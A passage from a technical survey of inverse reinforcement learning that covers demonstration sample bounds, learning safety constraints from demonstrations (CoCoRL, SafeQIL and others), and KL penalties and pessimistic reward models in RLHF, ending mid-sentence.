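Most of these results assume that we know the demonstrators' behaviour exactly. With a limited number of recordings, we only have estimates of their feature counts. Hoeffding's inequality, a relative of the Chernoff bounds that Huang and colleagues mention, tells us how many independent recordings are enough. To get all k feature counts within h of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to have

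$$m\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2h^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

recordings. Since each weight is between −1 and 1, errors of h in the k counts can change the expert's estimated return by at most kh. We can allow for this by adding kh to the tolerance. For five features, a discount factor of 0.95 and 95% confidence, the figures are:

| Recordings | Error in each feature count | Addition to the tolerance |
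|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 16.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

These additions are large compared with the tolerance of 0.5 in Huang and colleagues' gridworld. In the field of grass and gravel, a tolerance of 5 ruled out no rewards, so 1,000 recordings would not be enough if we relied on this bound.

Far fewer recordings may be enough in practice, because the bound is based on the worst case, in which the counts vary between recordings as much as possible. If the expert always starts in the same place and neither the expert nor the environment behaves randomly, a single recording gives the exact counts. The recording has to be long enough, because stopping early leaves out later visits. With a discount factor of 0.95, stopping after 104 steps changes each count by less than 0.1.

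### What the features leave out

More recordings don't help if the features leave out something the expert cared about. Suppose the expert took the grass because there was broken glass on the gravel, and the agent has no feature for glass. The agent can't learn to avoid glass, because no choice of weights penalises it.

The agent also misinterprets the expert's choice. With grass at −0.6 and gravel at −0.4, the expert appears to have lost 1 for no reason, as if by mistake. If the tolerance is 0.5, the agent again concludes that grass is worth at least −0.43 and crosses the ten cells. Other experts who avoid the glass would seem to confirm this conclusion.

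Raising the tolerance to 1 would bring the true weights of grass and gravel back into the set, but the agent would still walk over glass whenever the route otherwise looked good. Bayesian methods have the same problem, because their posterior covers only weights for the features they have.

Some methods, including Kim and colleagues', give every combination of state and action its own reward. They could learn to avoid the cell where the glass was, but not glass in other cells. If the state doesn't record whether glass is present, they also can't distinguish that cell before and after somebody sweeps it. A person therefore has to notice the omission and add a feature.

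### Asking for corrections

An agent that can ask for more demonstrations can learn things the original ones don't show. Suppose the agent must choose between a direct route over six cells of grass and two of unfamiliar water, and a detour over twelve cells of grass, where each grass cell is worth −0.1. If an optimal expert facing this choice crossed the water, the agent would learn that the direct route is no worse than the detour, and therefore that each water cell is worth at least −0.3.

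*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that faces a series of tasks and gets a demonstration from a person each time it does badly. The person's reward has two parts. The agent knows the part specific to each task, such as a reward for parking a car, but not the part that stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers. Without learning the second part, the agent might park successfully but box in the neighbouring cars.

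Their algorithm is based on the ellipsoid method:

1. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible weights for the unknown part and proposes the best policy for the weights at its centre.
2. If the policy's shortfall is within a permitted loss, the person does nothing. Otherwise, they demonstrate the optimal policy.
3. The demonstrated policy is better than the agent's under the true weights but not under those at the centre. The agent discards the half of the ellipsoid where its own policy would be better, and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest.

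Each correction shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed proportion. Weights very close to the true ones are never discarded, because under them the agent's policy would still be worse than the demonstrated one. The volume therefore can't fall below a certain size, which limits the number of corrections to

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{e}$$

where d is the number of features and e is the permitted loss after scaling returns to lie between −1 and 1. With five features, a discount factor of 0.95 and a permitted loss of 0.5 before scaling, the limit is about 450 corrections. With 25 features it is about 12,900. The limit holds for any sequence of tasks, even one chosen to make the agent fail.

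Amin and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, the number of corrections in the worst case grows at least in proportion to d. An adversary can ask about one feature at a time and set the task reward so that both answers are equally likely. The agent is then wrong about half the time, and each answer only halves the uncertainty about one feature.

The agent needs far fewer demonstrations if it can design the tasks. Suppose every state offers a choice between staying there and moving to a reference state with a reward of zero, and the agent adds a bonus of 0.5 for staying. If the expert stays, the state's own reward must be at least −0.5. By adjusting the bonuses after each demonstration, the agent can halve the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so seven demonstrations are enough to find every reward to within 0.01. But each demonstration has to show what the expert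 would do in every state, and real environments can rarely be rearranged like this.

The limit on corrections could also help detect false assumptions. If the person has to correct the agent more often than the theorem allows, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false. For example, a feature may be missing or the person's demonstrations may not be optimal. With 25 features, however, it could take thousands of corrections to exceed the limit.

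The limit is on the number of mistakes, not the harm they do. The agent acts as if the weights at the centre were correct, without guarding against worse ones. In the basic version, the person can review a policy before the agent uses it. Amin and colleagues also describe a more practical version, in which the person watches the agent act and looks for bad actions. The person then demonstrates what to do from the state where the agent went wrong, since a demonstration from the usual start might never reach that state.

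Single demonstrations are noisy, so in this version the agent collects a batch of them before each update. With 100 states, a discount factor of 0.95, a permitted loss of 0.1 on the scaled returns and 95% confidence, the formulas give a batch size of 49 mistakes, each followed by a 96-step demonstration.

### Choosing what to ask

An agent can also ask for help before it makes a mistake. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) let the agent choose the starting state for each expert demonstration. After each demonstration, the agent updates a posterior over rewards, as in Bayesian IRL. It aims for a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) policy, one whose regret against the best policy is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the permitted regret, not the expert's tolerance.

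Asking about the states where the expert's behaviour is hardest to predict can waste questions. Suppose that in one state, one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1. The agent already knows which to choose, but it doesn't know exactly how often a noisy expert would choose it. In another state, two actions are each worth 2 or 3, and the agent doesn't know which is better. Bajgar and colleagues show that an earlier rule selects the first state, although only an answer about the second could improve the agent's policy.

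The PAC-EIG rule compares the agent's chosen action in each state with each alternative. It classifies the choice as correct if the alternative is no better, approximately correct if the alternative is better by less than ε(1 − γ), and incorrect otherwise. The agent then asks for the demonstration that it expects to provide the most information about these classifications. The threshold is small because losses add up over a run. If each choice loses less than ε(1 − γ), the total discounted loss is less than ε.

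Bajgar and colleagues prove that until the agent reaches the PAC standard, there is always some question with at least a minimum expected amount of information. Since the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it must reach the standard eventually. With S states, A actions and an expert whose noise level is β, the expected number of questions is at most

$$\frac{4\ln(3)\,S^2A^3(A-1)^4}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/\beta}\big)^2}$$

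For 100 states, four actions, a noise level of 0.25, a discount factor of 0.9, and ε and δ both equal to 0.1, this comes to about 1.5 trillion questions. The theorem guarantees that the process ends, but it doesn't help in planning how many demonstrations to collect.

In tests, the agent needed far fewer questions. On a 10 × 10 grid with random rewards and two possible starting states, it reached the PAC standard for ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 questions, each asking for the expert's action in a single state. It used a version of the rule that gives more weight to states the agent expects to visit often. The unweighted version did about as well as an earlier rule based on value at risk. On an 8 × 8 grid where every state was an equally likely start, that earlier rule roughly matched the new ones.

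Another test included a "jail" that the agent could not leave, where all actions were equally good. Under an earlier rule based on unpredictability, the agent kept requesting demonstrations in the jail because a noisy expert acts at random there, and it learned nothing useful. Under the new rule, it found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

The agent in these tests knew the transition probabilities and the expert's noise level, and it started with a suitable prior. It computed its 90% confidence from its own posterior. If the agent overestimates the expert's reliability, it will treat the expert's mistakes as strong evidence and may stop asking questions too early.

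## Can demonstrations teach limits as well as goals?

So far, a single reward has represented everything people care about, which means a large enough gain can outweigh any harm. But people treat some things as limits that no gain can justify exceeding. A driver in a hurry may choose a faster road but still keep to the speed limit.

A constrained MDP separates goals from limits. It has a reward r, as before, and one or more cost functions c_j, each with a budget b_j. The agent looks for a policy π that solves

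$$\max_\pi\ E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_j(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b_j\ \text{ for every }j$$

Extra reward can't make up for exceeding a limit. If the designer knows the costs, each limit adds one linear inequality to the linear program over occupancy measures. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the limits aren't specified, so the agent has to infer them from demonstrations by people who keep to them.

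Each limit applies to the average cost over runs, so a policy can meet the limit and still exceed it in some runs. A limit of zero is stricter because costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the chance of a run with any cost is zero.

Either a vase weight of −0.6 or a vase budget of zero could explain why the cleaning robot's expert stopped before the vase. In the longer corridor, a robot using that weight would go on and break the vase, but one with a budget of zero would stop.

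### Why a reward may not carry a limit

In a simple example, a car can go fast or slow at each step. Going fast earns a reward of 1 and uses 1 unit of a budget, while going slow earns and uses nothing. The budget allows an average of 0.5 units per step, so the best policy is to go fast half the time.

Suppose an observer who doesn't know about the budget uses inverse reinforcement learning to explain this behaviour. An optimal driver would mix the two actions only if they were equally good, so they must have equal value under the inferred reward. But then always going fast is optimal too, and an agent trained on this reward could use twice the budget.

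In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues use a similar one-state example to prove that in some constrained MDPs, every reward that IRL could return has unsafe optimal policies. This happens because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained MDP may have no deterministic policy that respects the limits.

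Knowing the driver's reward doesn't solve the problem. Adding a fine of 1 for going fast makes the driver indifferent. A second driver with the same budget who gains 2 from going fast will also go fast half the time, but making that driver indifferent takes a fine of 2. No single fine fits both drivers, although they obey the same limit. An agent that learned the fine from the first driver and then worked for the second would always go fast.

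If the budget were zero, any fine above 2 would keep both drivers slow. A large enough penalty can therefore have the same effect as a strict ban, but the demonstrations don't show how large a penalty the next driver would need, since that driver might gain 3 from speeding.

### Finding forbidden places when the reward is known

Early methods for learning limits assumed that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) reason that if a good demonstrator passes up a route with higher reward that breaks no known rule, the route must break an unknown one.

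In the earlier example, the expert avoided broken glass on the gravel and so seemed to lose 1 unit of reward for no reason. If we know the weights of grass and gravel and trust the expert, this loss is evidence that something on the gravel route is forbidden, even if we have no feature for glass.

Chou and colleagues work out which cells are forbidden by giving each cell an unknown that is 1 if it is forbidden and 0 if not. Every cell on a demonstrated route must be 0, and every route that scores better than the demonstration must contain at least one 1. An integer program, which is like a linear program but with whole-number unknowns, finds values that meet these conditions. The most informative of the better-scoring routes are those that differ only slightly from the demonstration. If such a route contains only one cell that the demonstration doesn't, that cell must be forbidden.

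On a 5 × 5 grid there are about 34 million possible sets of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256 if we use only the fact that the demonstrated cells are safe. If we also use the higher-reward routes that the demonstrators passed up, three remain. More demonstrations can't distinguish between those three, because no higher-reward route passes through only one of the two cells still in doubt.

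This method can only identify forbidden cells near the edge of a forbidden region. A route into the middle also crosses the edge, so a forbidden edge is enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided that route. The method also needs nearly optimal demonstrators. If the cost of their routes may be up to 10% above the minimum, we can rule out only routes whose cost is below the demonstrated cost divided by 1.1. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) continues this work with tests on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm, and notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations.

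Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for a noisy demonstrator. They assume, as in maximum entropy IRL, that the demonstrator is exponentially more likely to take routes with higher reward. Forbidding a state removes every route through it and makes the others more likely. Suppose the known reward implies a 40% chance of passing through some state, but the demonstrator never does. Forbidding that state multiplies the probability of every remaining route by 1/0.6, which makes a set of ten demonstrations about 165 times as likely. The algorithm forbids the state whose removal most increases the probability of the demonstrations, then repeats.

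Forbidding a state that the demonstrator never visited can't make the demonstrations less likely, so the algorithm needs a limit on how many states it forbids. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty on the number of forbidden states, with a weight that the designer has to choose. For larger tasks, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the list of forbidden states with a neural network that estimates how likely each action is to be safe.

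With only one task, a rule that forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do fits the demonstrations perfectly. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) therefore uses several tasks with the same limits. If one driver avoids a road and another uses it, the road can't be forbidden. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also uses several tasks. In each round, the learner finds a good policy under its current constraint, then refits the constraint to separate the states it visited from those the expert visited. This method still requires knowing the reward for each task.

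### Certifying mixtures of safe behaviour

Lindner and colleagues drop the assumption of known rewards. Their method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), lets demonstrators pursue different unknown goals as long as they all keep to the same limits. It also assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each demonstrator's feature counts.
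2. Form the convex hull of these counts, which is the set of all their weighted averages.
3. Write each flat side of the hull as a limit, and find the best policy for a new reward within those limits.

Every policy in the hull is safe. Write u_j for the weights of cost j and μ_i for the counts of demonstrator i. If a policy's counts are an average of the demonstrators' with weights λ_i, its cost is

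$$u_j\cdot\sum_i\lambda_i\mu_i=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(u_j\cdot\mu_i)\ \le\ \sum_i\lambda_i b_j=b_j$$

The inequality holds because each demonstrator is within budget and the λ_i sum to 1. The agent doesn't need to learn the cost weights or the budgets.

Suppose one safe driver has a count of 2 for speeding and 1 for following too closely, and another has counts of 1 and 3. CoCoRL certifies a policy with counts of (1.5, 2), the even mixture of the two. It does not certify (2, 3), even though one driver speeds that often and the other follows too closely that often, because the true limit might be that twice the speeding count plus the following count can't exceed 5. Both drivers meet this limit exactly, but (2, 3) gives 7.

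If a third safe driver has counts of (1, 1), the hull becomes a triangle. It contains all pairs of counts where both are at least 1 and twice the speeding count plus the following count is at most 5. A driver who never speeds or follows too closely is outside the triangle, because CoCoRL doesn't assume that less of a feature is safer. A designer who knows that both features only do harm could drop the two lower limits.

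With one demonstrator, the hull is a single point, so the agent has to match that demonstrator's feature counts exactly, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

No method could certify a larger set as safe without further assumptions. The true limits might coincide with the sides of the hull, in which case every policy outside it would be unsafe. The demonstrators would still be within the limits, and they could also be optimal, for instance if their rewards were all zero.

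If we assume that the demonstrators are optimal and have real preferences, we can also identify some policies as unsafe. Suppose the driver at (1, 3) strictly prefers those counts to (2, 1). Because the driver's reward is linear, going further in the same direction, to (0.5, 4), would be better still. The driver didn't do this, so (0.5, 4) must either be impossible or break a limit. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent could choose its questions by looking at the policies it can't yet classify as safe or unsafe.

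### How many demonstrations CoCoRL needs

The agent will be safe as long as the demonstrators are safe, but it needs varied demonstrators to find the best safe policy. With linear rewards and limits, some corner of the true safe set is always optimal. If the demonstrators are optimal, and their rewards come from the same distribution as the agent's future tasks, they will eventually reveal the corners the agent needs for those tasks. For a safe set with 10 corners, Lindner and colleagues' bound shows that about 1,060 demonstrations are enough to give the agent a 95% chance of matching the best safe policy on a new task. With 100 corners, the number rises to about 15,200.

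The result extends to noisy demonstrators, but with four features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a moderate noise level, the bound exceeds a billion billion demonstrators. A noisy demonstrator will also almost never land exactly on a corner, so the agent's loss should become small but not reach zero.

The agent also has to estimate the feature counts from recordings, so it may slightly exceed a budget. With four limits, 200 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 48,400 as the number of recordings needed of each demonstrator to keep any overrun below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The paper's formula gives about 19,400, but that figure is too low because the proof omits a square from the standard inequality it uses.

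It is rarely practical to have one person drive the same route 48,400 times. The agent can instead shrink the hull to allow for the uncertainty, but if the uncertainty is large, the shrunken hull may be empty. If we have only one recording of each demonstrator, we can assume that each recorded run was within budget, which is a stronger assumption than that the demonstrator is safe on average.

### Gridworlds and a road junction

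Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10 × 10 grids with 20 goal cells, 10 cells that the agent may visit only a limited number of times, and four limits. They compared it with three versions of IRL, one of which knew every demonstrator's reward and had to learn only a shared penalty. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies, and their return approached the best safe return as demonstrations accumulated. None of the IRL versions learned safe policies.

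They also compared CoCoRL with an idealised imitator that stored every demonstrator's policy and chose the best one for each new task. On the same grid, the imitator did exactly as well as CoCoRL, even with new goals. The theory predicts this, because a linear reward always has a best point at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstration. CoCoRL did better when the environment changed. The demonstrators had moved at random one time in five. On a new grid with no random movement, their stored policies broke the limits, while CoCoRL planned new policies whose feature counts stayed within the hull.

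The second test used a simulated four-way junction. A policy counted as safe even if it sped in up to 20% of steps, followed too closely in up to 20%, left the road in up to 10% and collided in up to 5%.

In one version, the demonstrators only turned left or right and the agent had to go straight. In another, the demonstrations came from traffic with cautious drivers, and the agent faced aggressive ones. CoCoRL kept to the limits in both versions and earned high returns with about 200 demonstrations. Crashes also reduced the reward, and the IRL agents usually avoided them. But these agents ignored the speed limit and the safe following distance when obeying them would have reduced their reward. They broke the limits more often on the new task, probably because the learned penalty was the wrong size for the new reward, as with the two drivers and their fines.

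CoCoRL achieved its safety record partly because the agent stood still before the junction, earning no reward, when its search found no policy inside the hull. The tests also used computer-generated demonstrations that were safe by design, so they don't show what happens when a driver is wrongly assumed to be safe.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) takes a different approach to unknown rewards. It sorts demonstrations into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward to each group by maximum entropy IRL, and infers limits that all the groups share.

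### Staying close to familiar states

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that learns by trial and error with a reward it can observe. It uses demonstrations to judge which states are likely to be safe, without trying to recover the limits themselves.

Some researchers object to methods that score a whole run by multiplying together the estimated probability that each step is safe. A run of 100 steps, each 99% likely to be safe, scores only 0.37, and a single unfamiliar step can make the entire run count as unsafe. An agent trained this way may become very cautious, and it has little reason to return to safety after one bad step.

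SafeQIL instead trains a classifier to estimate the probability p that a state comes from the demonstrations. In effect, the agent then receives

$$p\,r+(1-p)\ln p$$

where r is the task reward. With a task reward of 1, this is about 0.89 when p is 0.9, 0.15 when p is 0.5, and −1.97 when p is 0.1. The agent can therefore improve its return by heading back to familiar states.

SafeQIL also penalises the estimated return for an unfamiliar state when it exceeds the estimate for the demonstrator's action in the closest demonstrated state. This is meant to stop the agent from taking risks based on overestimated returns in states that nobody has shown to be safe.

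If the agent's experience looked just like the demonstrations, the best possible classifier would output 0.5 everywhere, so the agent would lose part of its reward even for copying the demonstrator perfectly.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. For each task, a person provided 40 zero-cost demonstrations by keyboard. They compared SafeQIL with methods including SAC, the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm it builds on; VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over constraints; and SAC-GAIL, which only imitates. The table gives the average reward, then the average cost, over three random seeds.

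| Task | Person | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past hazards | 11.4; 0 | 27.5; 49 | 5.3; 34 | 21.9; 63 | 7.2; 45 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3; 0 | 58.8; 392 | 27.1; 29 | 26.3; 5 | 11.9; 34 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1; 0 | 19.5; 299 | −3.8; 70 | −14.1; 35 | 0.1; 98 |
| Push an object with a car | 7.5; 0 | 1.5; 245 | −0.6; 57 | −9.1; 56 | 0.8; 88 |

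SafeQIL's cost was between 30% and 93% lower than SAC's. On the circling task, SafeQIL also earned more reward than the person. On the other three tasks it earned much less than the person, who incurred no cost, so safety on those tasks didn't require giving up so much reward.

Papadopoulos and Vouros measure the balance between caution and reward by dividing the percentage reduction in cost by the percentage reduction in reward, both relative to SAC. SafeQIL scores 0.38, 1.71, 0.64 and 0.54 on the four tasks, which is the best result only on the first. When the measure also penalises variation between seeds, SafeQIL is best on the first and third. They argue that it is more dependable across tasks than its rivals, which is fair, since each rival did very badly on at least one task. But an agent with zero reward and zero cost would score 1, which beats SafeQIL on three of the four tasks.

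They also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time on the first task. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the cost rose from 34 to 45. Without the limit on estimated returns, the average cost fell to 29 but varied much more between seeds. With only three seeds, this is weak evidence that the limit helps.

More demonstrations generally made results worse for SafeQIL and most of the other methods. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the person's driving style changed between recording sessions, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions. Varied demonstrations help CoCoRL, because each new safe style can only enlarge the hull.

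### Safe demonstrators or good ones?

These methods need different things from their demonstrators:

| Method | Demonstrator's reward | Demonstrations must be | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Known | Safe and close to optimal | Cells that must be forbidden |
| Scobee and Sastry | Known | Safe, and more often good than bad | A likely set of forbidden states |
| CoCoRL | Unknown | Safe | Limits on feature counts |
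| SafeQIL | Observed | Safe | A policy that favours familiar states |
| Maxmin policy | Unknown | Within ε of optimal | The best worst-case return |

Somebody who drives to work at walking pace is safe but far from optimal. CoCoRL can use this demonstration unchanged. A maxmin agent with a small tolerance would infer that arriving sooner matters little. A tolerance large enough to allow for such a slow driver would make the demonstration nearly uninformative.

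CoCoRL is just as vulnerable to an unsafe demonstrator. If a reckless driver with counts of (4, 4) joins the safe driver at (2, 1), CoCoRL certifies their equal mixture, (3, 2.5), as safe. That mixture scores 8.5, above the limit of 5, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

CoCoRL also needs someone to write the reward for the new task. If that reward omits something that matters, the learned limits can prevent the resulting harm only if the features capture it. This approach makes sense when the designer can state the goal but not everything to avoid. If the goal itself is unclear, the agent still has to infer a reward.

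Both approaches are cautious about anything the demonstrators never encountered, but CoCoRL is stricter. If no demonstrator ever touched water, every point in the hull has a water count of zero, so the agent may not enter water however long the detour. The hull also limits how long the detour can be. Suppose these demonstrators crossed between four and ten cells of grass, and the agent faces the earlier choice between a route with six cells of grass and two of water and a detour over twelve cells of grass. The hull permits neither route, so the agent needs either a default action already known to be safe or a demonstration of a longer walk.

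## Does the approach carry over to neural networks and language models?

The methods so far need a short list of features and a planner that finds the best policy for any reward. Language models have neither, because nobody can list the features that make an answer to an arbitrary question good, and training a large model on even one reward takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues' method and Bayesian IRL both have to plan for a great many rewards.

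### Replacing the planner with gradient steps

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove the planner. Their method, PG-BROIL, keeps BROIL's objective, a weighted average of the mean return and the CVaR over a sample of possible rewards. The policy is now a neural network, and the method improves it a little at a time by making actions more likely if they turned out better than usual. Each update has four steps:

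1. Run the current policy and record the runs.
2. Score the same runs under every sampled reward.
3. Find the threshold σ* that solves the CVaR formula. Some sampled reward always gives a return equal to a solution, so the program only has to try each return in turn.
4. Make each recorded action more or less likely, in proportion to its weight.

The weight of the action taken at step t is

$$w_t=\sum_i p_i\,A_i(s_t,a_t)\Big(\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf 1[v_i\le\sigma^*]\Big)$$

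where p_i is the probability of reward i, v_i is the policy's return under it, and A_i is how much better the action was than the policy's usual choice under it. The last factor is 1 if reward i is among the worst few per cent and 0 otherwise. With ten equally likely rewards, α = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the worst reward supplies 55% of the total weight and each of the others supplies 5%. Considering more rewards takes more arithmetic but no more runs, and the runs are usually the expensive part.

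In one test, a simulated robot can reach its goal by crossing a grey region that is worth +5 on average but has a 5% chance of being worth −500. The robot goes straight through the region when λ is high and almost entirely round it when λ is low. Training became unstable near λ = 0, the setting closest to a maxmin policy. The λ = 0 policy did no better than the λ = 0.2 policy on the mean or the CVaR, and did worse on at least one. Javed and colleagues suspect the instability comes from the factor that switches between 0 and 1, since a small change in the policy can change which rewards count as the worst.

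Another robot had to learn from three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations that it should pick up litter and stay out of a grey border:

| Method | Litter collected | Steps in the grey border |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Optimise the most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Optimise the average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.8 | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The most likely reward gave some credit just for being in the white area inside the border, and Javed and colleagues think the second robot mostly stayed there to collect it. Many of the other sampled rewards penalised the white area, so idling was risky under PG-BROIL and the robot worked instead. Caution led the maxmin cleaning robot to switch itself off, but it made this robot more active because idling no longer guaranteed a return of zero.

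These results are for the best value of λ that Javed and colleagues tried. The designers also supplied the three yes-or-no features, which indicated whether the robot was in the grey area, in the white area, or picking up litter. PG-BROIL doesn't need a planner, but it still needs a list of features. Javed and colleagues left learning from raw images to later work.

### A penalty for straying

Language models usually get their reward from a second neural network, called a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the reward model until it tends to score the preferred answer higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form, a whole answer counts as a single action, so answering a prompt is a one-step decision.

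A reward model doesn't need a list of features, but it is still only one of many rewards that fit the comparisons. It is least reliable for answers unlike those that people compared, and training can push the language model towards exactly such answers. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

$$E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a)}$$

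Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two sets of probabilities are, in units called nats. Here β is the strength of the penalty, not an expert's noise level. If the reference gives some answer one time in a thousand and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty.

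The reference is usually the same language model just after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce good example answers. This fine-tuning is a form of behavioural cloning, so the penalty keeps the model close to demonstrated behaviour.

### The adversary inside the penalty

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximising the penalised reward amounts to playing a game against an adversary who can alter the reward. For a single prompt, let Δ(a) be the amount the adversary subtracts from the reward of answer a. Then

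$$E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})=\min_\Delta\Big\{E_\pi[r-\Delta]+\beta\ln E_{\rm ref}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\Big\}$$

The first term on the right is the agent's return under the altered reward. The second is a penalty that limits the adversary, and it rises fastest when the adversary lowers the reward for answers that the reference policy gives often.

To prove this, take any Δ and use it to tilt the reference policy:

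$$q(a)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=E_{\rm ref}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so

$$0\ \le\ \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})-E_\pi[\Delta]+\beta\ln Z$$

Moving the first KL term to the other side and adding E_π[r] to both sides shows that no Δ can bring the adversary's total below the penalised reward. The two are equal when q equals π, which happens when Δ(a) = β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)). The adversary therefore lowers the reward for answers that the new policy gives more often than the reference did, and raises it for those it gives less often.

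Adding a constant to every Δ lowers the first term by exactly as much as it raises the second. We can therefore choose the constant that makes the charge zero, which leaves an ordinary worst case over a set of rewards:

$$E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})=\min_\Delta E_\pi[r-\Delta]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_{\rm ref}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\le 1$$

Every term in the average on the right is positive, so the adversary can subtract at most β ln(1/π_ref(a)) from answer a. With β = 1, that limit is 0.69 for an answer the reference gives half the time and 13.8 for one it gives once in a million. Huang and colleagues' agent assumes the worst about any terrain the expert never encountered. The KL penalty also guards against unfamiliar answers, but the limit on what the adversary can subtract rises gradually as answers become rarer under the reference.

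Suppose the reference gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time. The reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2, and β is 1.

| Policy | Average score | Most the adversary can subtract | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Same as the reference | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| B 23% of the time | 1.23 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| Always B | 2 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

The agent would always choose B without the penalty, but with it, the best policy chooses each answer with probability proportional to π_ref(a)e^{r(a)/β}, so it chooses B 23% of the time. The adversary then makes both answers worth 1.16, so the agent can't gain by changing these probabilities.

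The second row shows that the penalty protects the agent only if the reward model is roughly right, on average, about the reference policy's own answers, because the adversary can't lower that policy's average return. In that respect the penalty resembles measuring the agent's margin over an expert. Unlike Huang and colleagues' consistent reward set, the set of rewards here surrounds one learned reward, and its size depends on β. A larger β protects against larger errors but lowers the return the agent can guarantee. The designer has to choose β, as with the tolerance ε, and the proof doesn't show that the true reward lies within the set.

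### Pessimism about the reward itself

Rarity is only a rough guide to where a reward model is wrong. A designer could instead estimate the uncertainty directly, for example by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score for each answer with a probability distribution p over scores. They show that the cautious way to summarise it is

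$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

For the earlier shortcut, which returned 10 under nine rewards and −20 under a tenth, the formula gives 6.6 when β is 100, 5.2 when β is 30, −0.7 when β is 10 and −17.7 when β is 1. The result approaches the mean of 7 as β grows and the worst case of −20 as β shrinks, so β adjusts the degree of caution much as BROIL's λ does. Hahami and colleagues truncate the formula's series expansion to obtain another common rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. β also sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a designer who follows the formula and raises β to keep the model closer to the reference also gets a less pessimistic reward.

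*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic and tests whether the KL penalty is still useful. The penalty improved the policy a lot when the reward model was an ordinary one, but made it worse when the reward model was pessimistic. This suggests that pessimism and the penalty protect against much of the same risk, and that using both can be more cautious than necessary.

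### Why imitating good answers helps

A designer can also let the comparisons limit the adversary, which is closer to what Huang and colleagues do with demonstrations. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) choose the policy π that maximises

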